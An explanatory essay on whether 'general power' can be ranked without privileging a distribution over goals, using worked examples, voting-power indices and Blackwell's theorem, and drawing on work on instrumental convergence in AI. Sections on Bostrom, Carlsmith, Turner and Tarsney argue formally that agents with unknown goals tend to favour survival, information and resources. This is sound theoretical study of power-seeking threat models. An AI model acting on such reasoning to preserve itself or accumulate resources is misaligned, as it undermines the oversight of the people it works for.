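# Whether General Power Can Be Defined Without a Privileged Distribution over Goals

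## What "able to achieve a wide range of goals" leaves open

Power, in one common sense, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. This is often called "general power" to distinguish it from the ability to achieve one particular goal, such as winning a chess match. Political philosophers, welfare economists, decision theorists and researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) all work with versions of this idea. A rich person usually has more general power than a poor one, and a free person more than a prisoner, and we seem able to know this without asking what any of them wants. But it is hard to say who has more general power without first deciding which goals count, and how much.

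A small example introduces the vocabulary. Ines can spend Sunday in town or on the coast. In town she can go to a concert, see a film or play chess, and she is sure to get whichever she picks. On the coast she can swim or book a boat. If she books a boat, there is a 50% chance that the wind is right and she sails; otherwise she swims.

An *outcome* is one way things could turn out, described at the model's level of detail. The five outcomes here are concert, film, chess, swim and sail. A *goal* is a ranking or scoring of outcomes. A narrow goal might score sailing 1 and everything else 0, while a more ordinary goal would give each outcome its own number. A *position* is the situation an agent is in, considered only for what the agent could bring about from there. Town is one position and the coast is another. A position's *menu* is the set of options Ines can choose from there. The coast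 menu contains swimming for certain and a *lottery*, which is a probability distribution over outcomes, with even chances of sailing and swimming. A *weighting over goals* assigns each goal a weight for how much it counts, and it is a *distribution* if the weights sum to one.

Most people would probably say that Ines has more general power in town, where she has three sure things instead of one sure thing and a gamble. That judgment already depends on several decisions about goals.

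### Three definitions and the choices behind them

Much of the recent interest in general power comes from arguments that advanced AI systems would seek it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 claim that some instrumental values are "convergent". An agent that attains such a value is more likely to see its goal "being realized", and this holds across many situations and for "a wide range of final goals", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue it. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The usual candidates for convergent values are survival, resources and better cognition.

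Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, says more bluntly that power is "extremely useful to accomplishing objectives—indeed, it is so almost by definition". He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, since having more options makes it more likely, other things equal, that they include an outcome the agent prefers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) bases a formal measure on a third formulation, Sattarov's view of power as "the ability to achieve a range of goals".

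Anyone comparing two positions with one of these definitions must first decide which goals are in the range. Bostrom's "wide range" has no stated limits, and a range can be wide and still omit every goal for which the coast is the better position. Counting options, as Carlsmith suggests, settles the range indirectly, through the choice of which options to list. Turner and colleagues need a mathematical object, so they treat goals as reward functions, which score each state of the world, with the scores added up over time. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers this a fairly specific assumption and prefers arbitrary scorings of final outcomes. Goals about the order of events raise a further problem. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give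 the example of eating an apple after finishing the coffee, a goal that no single state of the world satisfies unless the model's states also record what happened earlier.

The goals in the range also need weights, and counting them all equally is itself a choice of weights. Carlsmith's link between more options and a better chance of a preferred outcome depends on such a choice. Town offers three of the five outcomes for certain, but that gives Ines a three-in-five chance of being able to get her favourite there only if each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite. Bostrom's wording also leaves the weights open, since "a wide range" might mean many of the goals one can describe, or many of the goals that agents are at all likely to have. Sattarov's "range" doesn't specify the weights either, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, POWER, is "sensitive to choice of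 distribution".

Comparing success at one goal with success at another is the choice that people most easily overlook. The obvious way to get a single number for a position *x* is a weighted average. For each goal *g*, find the highest expected score (the average score, weighted by probability) that any item on the menu earns, multiply it by the weight *w*(*g*), and add up:

power(*x*) = Σ *w*(*g*) · best(*g*, *x*)

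Multiplying all of one goal's scores by ten doesn't change which outcomes or lotteries the goal favours, but it makes the goal's contribution to the sum ten times larger, just as multiplying its weight by ten would. So "every goal counts equally" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units. One could rescale every goal so that its best outcome scores 1 and its worst scores 0, but then a person who barely cares how Sunday goes counts as much as one who cares deeply about sailing.

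Counting the goals for which a position is better or worse avoids choosing units of success, but it treats a gain of one percentage point on one goal as equal to a gain of fifty on another. That is itself a way of comparing success across goals, and often a poor one. Bostrom's phrase about the chances of a goal "being realized" suits goals that an agent either attains or doesn't, but its meaning is unclear for a goal such as having as much money as possible.

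Heitzig and Potham (2026) make all these choices explicitly in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, because they want an AI system to protect and increase human power and so need to measure it. They define a goal as a set of states of the world in which the person counts as having got what she wanted, and they require every state to belong to at least one goal. Their neutrality axiom says that it makes no difference which goal has which level of success. Success is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. They note that this always lies between 0 and 1, which avoids the arbitrary units of utility functions and the "utility monsters" whose unbounded scores would outweigh everyone else's. They then raise each probability to an exponent greater than 1 (they argue for 2), so that a choice between two sure outcomes ranks above a choice between two coin tosses.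 The base-2 logarithm of the sum of the results is the person's power in bits.

This example applies the measure to Ines, leaving out the discount for delay and assuming that she always picks what best serves the goal in question. If the goals are the five single outcomes, town comes to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the coast to log₂(1 + ¼), or about 0.32. But people also have goals that several outcomes would satisfy, such as getting out on or into the water. Counting every non-empty set of outcomes as a goal gives 31 goals. Town guarantees 28. The coast guarantees 16 and offers an even chance at 8 more, which count for a quarter each. Town now comes to log₂ 28, or about 4.81 bits, and the coast to log₂ 18, or about 4.17. Changing only the list of goals has cut town's lead by about half, from 1.26 bits to 0.64. (Other changes to the list or the weights can reverse the order.) Heitzig and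 Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), rejects single end states as goals, partly because the resulting list behaves badly when the model of the world becomes more detailed.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who build on the measure, stress that it has no prior, meaning no probabilities over which goal the person actually holds. They also show that it equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the probability of success under a uniform prior. Both statements are correct, because a sum without weights gives each goal a weight of one and so produces the same ranking as a sum with equal weights.

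### Why "most" needs a measure

People who find weights awkward often say instead that power helps with most goals. When the list of goals is finite and each counts equally, "most" means more than half. For example, of the five goals that each score one outcome 1 and the rest 0, town is better for three and the coast for two, so town is better for most.

Real goals don't form such a list. If a goal can give each of Ines's five outcomes any score from 0 to 1, there are infinitely many goals, one for every point of a five-dimensional cube. Infinitely many favour town and infinitely many favour the coast. Counting can't show that either group is larger, because we can pair their members one to one, as we can pair the whole numbers with the even numbers.

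Counting can be replaced by a *measure*, a rule that gives sets of goals a size so that the sizes of separate sets add up. Length, area and volume are measures. The answer that volume in the cube gives depends on how one writes the goals down, though volume may seem the natural measure. Some goals score a concert 1, a swim 0 and a film some number *x* between them. Such a goal ranks the film above a coin toss between concert and swim when *x* is more than ½. By length, that is exactly half of these goals, which is not most. But one could label the same goals by *y* = *x*², with no loss of information. The condition then becomes *y* > ¼, which covers three quarters of the length, so most of the goals meet it. Nothing in the goals themselves gives a reason to spread them evenly by *x* rather than by *y*.

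So "most" still depends on a distribution. "Most goals" means more than half of them by some measure, and a measure whose total size is one is a distribution. Counting the entries of a finite list equally is also a choice of measure, though it is so familiar that the choice is easy to miss. Turner and colleagues get a finite count another way, by asking how many rearrangements of a goal's scores among the outcomes favour each position (five outcomes allow 120).

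### Describing, evaluating, predicting

How much the choice of weights matters depends on what the ranking is for, and writers on power want it for at least three purposes.

Some want "power" to describe what an agent could bring about from a given position, whatever the agent wants. Tarsney notes that the ordinary word is ambiguous, since it can also mean the ability to bring about what you yourself desire. If Ines detests chess, being in town gives her less power in this second sense, but her tastes don't change what she could bring about from there.

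Others want a measure of power for evaluation. Heitzig and Potham's measure, for example, is part of an objective that an AI system is to pursue on people's behalf. Their robot neither knows nor guesses which goals the people around it have, so treating all possible goals alike is a way of being fair to them. One can object that this gives trivial goals too much weight, but it is not a relevant objection that most people don't hold those goals.

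Bostrom and many later writers are interested in prediction. For them, a ranking by power is meant to indicate what an agent will seek when nobody knows its final goals, so the weights on goals must reflect how probable those goals are. Gallow takes this approach in *Instrumental Convergence?*, asking what instrumental rationality favours when an agent's desires are randomly selected. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires. Specifying what "randomly selected" means again requires a distribution over desires.

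Thorstad splits Bostrom's statement into Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second from the first. Thorstad thinks this inference needs its own argument, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. This seems right, and it also means that defending equal weights as a fair way to treat human goals does not justify using them to predict which goals an agent will have.

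### Complete, free of a privileged distribution, and predictive

The question is whether a single ranking of positions by general power can be complete, predictive, and free of a privileged distribution over goals. A ranking is *complete* if it compares every pair of positions. It is *predictive* if an agent whose goal nobody knows is at least as likely to choose a position as any other that ranks equal or lower, and more likely if the other ranks strictly lower. A distribution over goals is *privileged* if somebody claims it is the right one for judging power.

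Giving up one of the three makes the others much easier to get. Ranking positions only when one menu contains the other is predictive and needs no distribution, but it leaves town and the coast unranked. Counting the outcomes an agent can reach is complete and needs no distribution, but it predicts choices badly whenever agents care much more about some outcomes than others. Fixing a distribution lets us calculate which of any two positions an agent would more probably choose, although these pairwise predictions can form a cycle, as majority votes can. Tarsney argues that a notion of power derived from first principles alone, with no information about how agents come by their goals, must be either incomplete or non-predictive.

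The proposals in the literature differ mainly in what they give up or bring in:

- Dominance ranks one position above another only when it does at least as well for every goal, so that weights cannot matter.
- Counting permutations replaces a single distribution with all the rearrangements of one.
- Empowerment, a measure from information theory, gauges how much an agent's actions can influence later states, with no goals in the definition at all.
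- Some economists take the weights from a person's uncertainty about her own future tastes.
- Some philosophers of freedom weight the outcomes themselves, by how much they matter.
- Others look for goods, such as income and basic liberties, that are useful whatever a person wants.
- An observer can treat the distribution as a statement of her own ignorance about someone else's goals, and claim nothing more for it.

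Nearly all of these depend on how finely one divides outcomes. If the model has separate outcomes for hearing a concert from the front row and hearing it from the back, the town menu becomes longer, though Ines may not care where she sits.

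## Cases in which reweighting goals reverses the ranking

Adding to the list of Ines's Sunday goals cut town's lead over the coast but left town ahead. Other pairs of positions swap ranks when the weights change. Suppose Ines is considering moving to a city or a village. The table gives her chance of achieving each of four goals if she makes it her priority. The last column gives the share of people like her who have each goal, as a survey might find it.

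| Goal | City | Village | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find well-paid work | 90% | 30% | 40% |
| Make friends her own age | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Keep bees | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Grow most of her own food | 20% | 70% | 20% |

Two people who agree on every figure here could still disagree about which move gives Ines more general power, because they could weight the goals differently. If each goal counts for a quarter, the city averages 45% and the village 50%. If the goals count in proportion to the survey, the city averages 59% and the village 40%.

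The city's lead on the four goals is +60, +40, −70 and −50 percentage points, and the sign of the weighted sum of these gaps determines the overall ranking. Because some gaps are positive and others negative, some weights put the city ahead and others put the village ahead. The weights needn't be extreme in this example, since moving about a fifth of the way from equal weights to the survey's weights reverses the ranking.

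Equal weights suit an evaluation and the survey's weights suit a prediction, so neither weighting is a mistake. But the example may seem chosen to produce a reversal, since the city is plainly good for some things and the village for others. Perhaps the ranking would stay the same under different weightings if neither position favoured any particular outcome.

### Ruling out one outcome or favouring one

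A pair of positions from Tarsney tests this. In a version with four outcomes, suppose that Ines's employer will post her to one of four offices by drawing lots. In the *veto* position she can rule out one office, leaving each of the others a 1/3 chance. In the *boost* position she can raise one office's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others 1/6. Neither position favours any office, since she can veto or boost whichever she likes.

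If Ines would be content anywhere except one office, she scores the other three 1 and that one 0. With a veto she rules it out and is sure to be content, so she gets 1. With a boost she raises one of the good offices, but the bad one keeps its chance of 1/6, and she gets 5/6. If she wants one particular office and nothing else, the veto gives her 1/3 and the boost gives her 1/2. Tarsney calls agents of these kinds "easy to please" and "hard to please". The former mainly want protection from the worst outcomes and the latter a better chance of the best. (His argument that a ranking can't be both complete and predictive rests on such pairs.)

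A natural compromise is to draw each office's score independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The four scores, from lowest to highest, then average 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Vetoing the lowest gives an expected score of (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6. Boosting the highest gives 0.8/2 + (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6)/6, which is also 0.6.

The tie might look like evidence that the two positions really are equally powerful. To see why it is not, write the scores from worst to best as *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The veto is worth (*b* + *c* + *d*)/3 and the boost is worth *d*/2 + (*a* + *b* + *c*)/6. Subtracting gives

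veto − boost = (*b* + *c* − *a* − *d*)/6

So the veto is better exactly when the two middle scores add up to more than the best and the worst together. Replacing each score *s* with 1 − *s* turns a goal upside down, which changes the sign but not the size of the difference between these sums. Any distribution that makes each goal exactly as likely as its upside-down twin therefore produces a tie, and independent even draws give one such distribution. Using them amounts to assuming that agents are as often hard to please as easy to please, which is the point at issue.

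This tie depends on there being four offices. Tarsney defines the pair for any number *n* of outcomes: the veto gives each of the remaining *n* − 1 outcomes an equal chance, and the boost gives the favoured outcome a chance of 3/(*n* + 2) and each other outcome 1/(*n* + 2). If the values of the offices are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the veto averages 0.625 and the boost 0.6 with three offices, but with five the veto averages about 0.583 and the boost about 0.595.

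Treating the offices even-handedly means giving the same weight to wanting only the first office as to wanting only the third. It leaves open how much weight to give to wanting one office compared with being happy in any of three, and the ranking depends on that. These weights concern how an agent's satisfaction is spread over outcomes, and one can't learn that from the outcomes or the menus.

### Averages and majorities

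People who agree on the goals, the chances and the weights can also rank the same options differently because they combine the figures differently. Ines is choosing between a climbing course and a diving course, and she has three possible goals: getting fit, making friends and qualifying as a diver. The climbing course gives her chances of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and the diving course gives her 0.5, 0.5 and 1. With equal weights, the diving course has the higher average, about 0.67 against 0.4. But the climbing course ranks higher if the courses are compared by how many goals each is better for, since it is better for two of the three.

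A majority count ignores how much better one course is than the other for each goal. An average would also rank the climbing course first if getting fit and making friends each had ten times the weight of qualifying as a diver. The climbing course would then average 12/21 and the diving course 11/21. Another pair of courses would have different gaps, so different weights would be needed to match the majority ranking.

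Because the weights shift from pair to pair, majorities can go round in a circle. Suppose that three courses have chances of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 at three goals, in different orders:

| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Course B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Course C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A is better than B for two of the three goals and better than C for two. C is better than B for two. All three courses average 0.5.

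This also happens outside made-up tables. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which an agent can go north or north-east. They draw the reward for each state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and consider an agent that does not discount later rewards. Going north leads to a state with a POWER, their measure of average success, of 3/4, while going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of the goals, and going north-east for two thirds.

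From the northern position the agent can settle in any of three places, and the best of three uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages 3/4. From the north-eastern position it can settle in only two of them, and the best of two averages 2/3. For a third of the goals, the best place is the one that going north-east rules out, and going north gains 1/4 on average. For the other two-thirds, north is a detour to a place the agent could have reached sooner, and the loss from the detour shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more patient. For a patient agent, north is therefore much better for a minority of goals and slightly worse for the majority.

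Turner and colleagues explain the difference by saying that POWER depends on the mean, while the probability of being optimal reflects something more like a median. This seriously limits the use of averages for predicting what an agent will do. An observer who knew that the agent's goal came from the even distribution would still be wrong to bet on the direction with more POWER.

### Voting power under Canada's Victoria Charter

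Political scientists found a similar reversal when they tried to measure the power of voters. The 1971 Victoria Charter, a proposed package of changes to Canada's constitution, included a formula for later amendments. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Victoria Charter* (2019), an amendment would have needed the support of the federal government, Ontario, Quebec, at least two of the four Atlantic provinces, and at least two of the four western provinces with at least half of that region's population between them. Quebec rejected the package, and the formula never took effect.

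Straffin's *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices* (1977) is the standard source for what follows. The worked figures are in *Mathematics and Social Choice Theory*, lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Both the notes and the calculations here leave out the federal government and treat the ten provinces as the only voters. Given the populations at the time, the western condition required either British Columbia and at least one prairie province (Alberta, Saskatchewan or Manitoba), or all three prairie provinces.

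Two indices of voting power are in common use. In Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's index, from 1954, voters join a coalition one at a time, and a voter's power is the share of all possible orders in which their arrival makes the coalition large enough to win. John Banzhaf's index, from 1965, does not depend on order. It is the number of combinations of other votes in which a voter decides the result, rescaled so that all voters' shares add up to 100%.

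By the Shapley-Shubik index, each prairie province has 4.17% of the power and each Atlantic province has 2.98%. By the Banzhaf index, each prairie province has 5.45% and each Atlantic province has 5.94%. The two indices thus rank these provinces in opposite orders, though both are calculated correctly.

The disagreement comes from weighting the same cases differently. Of the 512 possible combinations of the other nine provinces' votes, an Atlantic province has a deciding vote in 24 and a prairie province in 22. The table sorts these deciding cases by how many of the other nine vote yes.

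| Others voting yes | Atlantic province decides | Prairie province decides | Weight of each case, Banzhaf | Weight of each case, Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 1/512 | 1/1260 |
| 6 | 12 | 10 | 1/512 | 1/840 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 1/512 | 1/360 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1/512 | 1/90 |

An Atlantic province decides only when exactly one of the other three Atlantic provinces has voted yes, so at least two provinces must be against the amendment. A prairie province can decide when everyone except British Columbia is in favour. The Shapley-Shubik index gives much more weight to such near-unanimous cases than the Banzhaf index does. It ranks the prairie province above the Atlantic province, at 4.17% to 2.98%, while the Banzhaf index ranks the Atlantic province higher, at 4.69% to 4.30% before rescaling.

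Straffin showed when each set of weights is right. Suppose that all provinces have the same probability *p* of voting yes on a given amendment, and that *p* varies between amendments, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Under this *homogeneity* assumption, the probability that a province's vote decides the result is its Shapley-Shubik index. For example, the probability that eight particular provinces of the other nine vote yes and the ninth votes no is *p*⁸(1 − *p*). Averaging this over all values of *p* gives 1/90, the weight in the table. Suppose instead that each province has its own probability of voting yes, drawn independently of the others' from a distribution that averages 1/2. Under this *independence* assumption, every combination of the other nine provinces' votes has probability 1/512, and the probability that a province's vote decides the result is its Banzhaf figure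 before rescaling.

If every province has the same known probability *p* of voting yes, an Atlantic province is more likely than a prairie province to decide the result when *p* is below about 0.57, and less likely when *p* is higher. Amendments with broad appeal therefore increase the relative power of the prairies. The Shapley-Shubik index averages over unpopular and popular amendments, and the prairies' advantage on the popular ones outweighs the Atlantic provinces' advantage on the rest.

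HKUST's lecturers think that Quebec and British Columbia would probably have acted independently and that the Atlantic provinces would have voted more alike. If the Atlantic provinces share one probability, the prairie provinces share another, and the remaining provinces are independent, a prairie province has about 7.7% of the power and an Atlantic province about 4.8%. If Quebec alone is independent and the other nine share a probability, a prairie province has 3.87% and an Atlantic province 3.07%. A prairie province has more power in both cases, but this result depends on how the provinces are assumed to vote, not on the amendment formula alone.

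This reversal resembles those in the earlier examples, but here the distribution is over the votes of the other provinces, which is what homogeneity and independence describe. A province's own probability of voting yes does not affect the chance that its vote decides the result. One can check this by giving a province two possible goals, passing an amendment and blocking it, and computing the chance that the amendment passes if the province votes yes and if it votes no.

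| Assumption about the others | Atlantic votes yes | Atlantic votes no | Prairie votes yes | Prairie votes no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 10.94% | 6.25% | 10.74% | 6.45% |
| Homogeneity | 25.99% | 23.02% | 26.15% | 21.98% |

Under independence, an Atlantic province can push the chance of passage both higher and lower than a prairie province can. It is better placed whether it wants the amendment passed or blocked, however these two goals are weighted. Under homogeneity, the prairie province is better placed for both goals. The ranking therefore depends on the assumption about the other provinces and not on how the province's own goals are weighted.

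In terms of positions and menus, changing that assumption changes what each position allows an agent to bring about but leaves the weights on the agent's goals as they were. How other people will act is a factual question that voting records could help to answer. For the city and the village, the chances are settled and the dispute is only about how much each goal should count. Distributions over other people's actions and over goals are still connected, because the other provinces' votes depend on their own preferences. Measuring a voter's power from the rules alone therefore requires some assumption about those preferences. HKUST's lecturers say that for general questions of power one should make only assumptions that do not discriminate among the voters. Homogeneity and independence both meet that condition, just as the goals of easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents can both be spread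 evenly over the four offices.

### Pairs that no reweighting can reverse

Some rankings stay the same under any weights. The simplest case is dominance, where one option is better for every goal, but the ranking is guaranteed only while the list of goals stays the same. If the list for Ines's move had contained only work and friends, the city would have ranked first under any weights. Adding beekeeping would have made the ranking depend on the weights.

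Some pairs have a more robust ranking that doesn't depend on a list of goals. Tarsney says that one position confers at least as much power as another if its menu includes everything on the other's. An agent can then do at least as well whatever its goal, because it can always pick the item it would have picked from the smaller menu. Suppose that Ines could narrow the lot to any two of the four offices, with an even chance of each. She could reproduce the result of any veto or any boost by choosing at random which two offices to keep. This position is therefore at least as good as the veto and the boost for every goal. It isn't always strictly better, because the veto already guarantees her success if she would be content in all but one office. Concentrating the weight on goals like that can produce a tie, but no weighting can reverse the ranking.

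In some pairs, even a tie is impossible unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney identifies these pairs by a stronger condition, that the smaller menu lies wholly in the interior of the larger one, so that the larger menu extends beyond it in every direction. A plain draw with a chance of 1/4 for each office lies in the interior of both the veto's menu and the boost's menu. Compared with the plain draw, the boost gains a third of the difference between the best score and the average score, and the veto gains a third of the difference between the average and the worst. Both gains are positive for anyone with a preference between offices, so she does better with either the veto or the boost than with the plain draw, although the veto and the boost can't be ranked against each other without weights.

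The extreme case is what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. If Ines could choose her office, she would get her best score whatever her goal, so no other position could do better under any weighting of goals.

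## Ranking positions without weights when one offers everything the other does

A free choice of office is the extreme case, but much smaller advantages also help Ines whatever she wants. If her employer adds a veto to the plain draw for the four offices, she can ignore it, so she is no worse off, whatever her goal.

The case for ranking positions without a distribution over goals is strongest when one position offers every option that another does. The first position then allows at least as much success at every goal, so no weighting of the goals can rank it below the second. The units used to measure success at each goal don't matter either, because the ranking doesn't require trading success at one goal against success at another.

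### An agent whose goal nobody knows

Tarsney develops this into a theory of what an agent will probably choose when nobody knows its goal. He models a position as the start of a decision tree. At some nodes the agent chooses, at others chance decides with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice node, which may include tossing a coin. Each strategy produces one lottery over outcomes, and the position's menu is the set of all these lotteries. Because the agent can mix strategies at random, the menu contains every mixture of the lotteries in it. With three outcomes, one can draw the menu as a region, without holes or dents, of a triangle in which each corner represents getting one outcome for certain.

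The agent gives every outcome a score from 0 to 1 and follows the strategy with the highest expected score. Tarsney concedes that this is a substantial assumption about rationality, but it doesn't limit which outcomes the agent can like. The scores are drawn at random from a distribution that he assumes is *symmetric*, meaning that shuffling a goal's scores among the outcomes doesn't change how likely the goal is. He also assumes it is *regular*, meaning that every region of the space of goals with positive volume has positive probability, and *almost surely non-uniform*, meaning that the agent has zero probability of being indifferent between all outcomes. He does not assume that goals are spread evenly or that the scores of different outcomes are independent.

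A *random agent* draws its goal from such a distribution and picks at random between equally good options. A ranking of positions is *weakly instrumentally convergent* if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher of two positions as the lower. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent always does so with probability 1. In each case the result must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions, so Tarsney privileges no distribution within this large family.

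He then defines four ways in which a position X can rank above a position Y.

| Relation | Condition | Tarsney's claim about a random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X's menu contains all of Y's menu and more | More likely to choose X (Proposition 1) |
| Interiority | Y's menu lies wholly in the interior of X's | Chooses X with probability 1 (Proposition 2) |
| Permuted inclusion | Y's menu fits inside X's, with room to spare, once one relabels the outcomes | At least as likely to choose X (Proposition 3) |
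| Permuted interiority | Y's menu fits in the interior of X's once one relabels the outcomes | More likely to choose X (Proposition 4) |

### Menus that contain other menus

The harder part of Proposition 1 is showing that a random agent is strictly more likely to choose the larger menu. Take a lottery that is on the larger menu but not on the smaller. Since the smaller menu is convex, a hyperplane can separate it from this lottery. The hyperplane corresponds to a goal for which the extra lottery scores higher than anything on the smaller menu. The same is true for all goals close enough to that one, and regularity gives this region of goals a positive probability. Agents with those goals choose the larger menu, while agents who gain nothing from it pick at random.

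The margin can be tiny. If a share *q* of agents gains something, a randomly chosen agent picks the larger menu with probability ½ + *q*/2, which is 50.05% if one agent in a thousand gains. Tarsney makes no claim about the size of the margin, because calculating it would require a particular distribution.

Interiority removes the ties, because an agent can take its favourite lottery from the smaller menu and move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The result is still on the larger menu, so any agent with a preference between outcomes gains (Proposition 2). This is close to what Gallow calls a trivial truth about power, but Tarsney points out that agents will also run some risk to gain such an advantage.

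How much risk an agent should accept depends on her goal. Suppose Ines can accept the plain draw or try for the boost, which raises one office's chance to 1/2, but trying has a probability *p* of sending her straight to the office she likes least. If she wants only one particular office, she should try whenever *p* is below 1/2. If she would be content anywhere except one office, she should try only when *p* is below 1/10. Interiority guarantees that every such threshold is above zero, whereas with inclusion alone some agents would accept no risk.

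The larger menu is at least as good for each agent separately, whatever the distribution. Proposition 1 adds the assumption of regularity, and Proposition 2 adds only the assumption that agents have some preference. None of this reasoning uses symmetry, so on these pairs Tarsney's result assumes as little about goals as one could reasonably ask.

### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney argues that these two relations cover several things that other writers have listed separately as useful for almost any goal. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left, which is whatever the world will do without it. If it survives, it could get the same lottery by doing nothing, or it could do other things. So survival ranks above destruction by inclusion, and usually by interiority. Tarsney admits to "a modicum of idealization" here. The argument holds only if other people treat an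 idle agent exactly as they would a dead one. A deposed king who lives quietly in exile may still prevent a peace that his death would allow, and if he wants peace above all, survival is not the better position for him.

Free information also adds options. Suppose Ines must choose on Sunday between a concert and the boat. If she chooses the boat, she has an even chance of sailing and otherwise swims. If she sees a reliable wind forecast first, she can sail when the wind is right and go to the concert when it isn't. That gives her a half chance of sailing and a half chance of the concert, which no mixture of her earlier options could do, because the boat always carried a risk of swimming. She also keeps all her earlier options, since she can ignore the forecast. Tarsney notes that this is closely related to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for someone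 who maximises expected utility.

Money, energy and computing power can raise an agent's chance of success at any goal, which would rank the richer position above the poorer by interiority. Tarsney thinks the case for resources is weaker than the case for survival or information, because few resources help with every goal.

### A precedent from statistics

Statisticians faced a similar problem when they compared sources of information. An *experiment*, in their sense, assigns each possible state of the world a probability distribution over results. An experiment's usefulness depends on the decision someone will base on it, and there are infinitely many possible decisions.

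*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) takes its definition of "more informative" from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. In any decision problem, each way of acting on an experiment's results leads to an expected loss in each state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it can achieve every list of expected losses that the other can. This is menu inclusion, with lists of losses in place of lotteries.

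Blackwell proved that judging the lists by a weighted average of losses over the states, by a plain average, or by the worst loss gives the same order of experiments, as long as one applies the standard to every decision problem. The weights do not matter because giving one state ten times the weight is the same as multiplying its losses by ten, which produces another decision problem that the definition already covers.

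He also connected the order to noise. If randomly scrambling the results of one experiment can imitate another, the imitated experiment is less informative. Suppose one test gives the right answer about a well's water 90% of the time and another gives it 80% of the time, whether the well is clean or contaminated. Reversing one in eight of the better test's answers at random turns it into the worse test, so anyone with the better test can do whatever the worse test would allow.

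The converse is harder, and in 1951 Blackwell could prove it only for two states of the world. Sherman and Stein each proved it for experiments with finitely many results, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) gives the modern statement that one experiment has the higher value in all decision problems if and only if the other is a noisy version of it. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) contains a stronger version, in which the available actions and the prior beliefs stay fixed and only the decision-maker's utility varies. Even then, better information in Blackwell's sense is equivalent to a larger set of attainable combinations of actions and states. As with Ines, the ranking is the same for every possible goal because one menu contains the other.

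Without weights, many experiments cannot be ranked against each other. Suppose one test never misses contamination but raises a false alarm at half of all clean wells, and another never raises a false alarm but misses half of the contaminated ones. Neither is a noisy version of the other. Someone who will drink only from a well that is certainly clean needs the first test, while someone who will seal only a well that is certainly contaminated needs the second. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) explains that Blackwell's order covers every decision problem, including those where only the distinction between two particular states matters, so an experiment that is worse at that distinction cannot rank higher.

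A weaker requirement makes more pairs comparable. Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, considers a decision-maker who sees the whole distribution of results and judges each option by its worst possible payoff. The two well tests then rank equally, because an official who tests every well in a county can work out the share that is contaminated from the share of positive results on either test. The extra comparisons come from restricting the kind of decision-maker, and the ranking is still partial.

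### Relabelling the outcomes

Inclusion leaves even very similar positions unranked. Suppose one position guarantees Ines only a concert and another guarantees her only a swim. Each menu has one item, and neither contains the other. But someone who knows nothing about Ines's tastes has no reason to think that either position would give her more power. Tarsney's permuted relations are meant to capture this. They treat two positions as equally powerful if swapping the outcomes' labels makes their menus identical, and treat one position as at least as powerful as another if its menu contains a relabelled copy of the other's.

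A goal and its relabelled twin are equally likely, and Tarsney infers from this symmetry that a random agent is as likely to prefer a menu to its relabelled copy as the reverse. Adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive, so the agent should be at least as likely to choose the larger menu as the original, which is Proposition 3.

The proposition guarantees no more than that, and Tarsney gives an example that shows why. Suppose there are three offices. One position is a fixed draw that gives the first, second and third offices chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other position offers a choice between two draws, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and one with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of the first two offices turns the fixed draw into the first of these, so the position with a choice ranks higher. But everyone who prefers the first office to the second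 takes the fixed draw, everyone with the opposite preference takes the position with a choice, and symmetry makes the two groups equally likely. The second draw in the pair benefits only people who would have chosen that position without it.

Interiority is supposed to rule this out. Some agents are almost indifferent between a menu and its relabelled copy but slightly prefer the original. If a larger menu surrounds the copy, it offers these agents something better than either, so they switch to it. Their switching gives the larger menu the advantage, which is the idea behind Proposition 4. The result is still not certain, since an agent who wants one office above all may prefer a smaller menu that favours that office.

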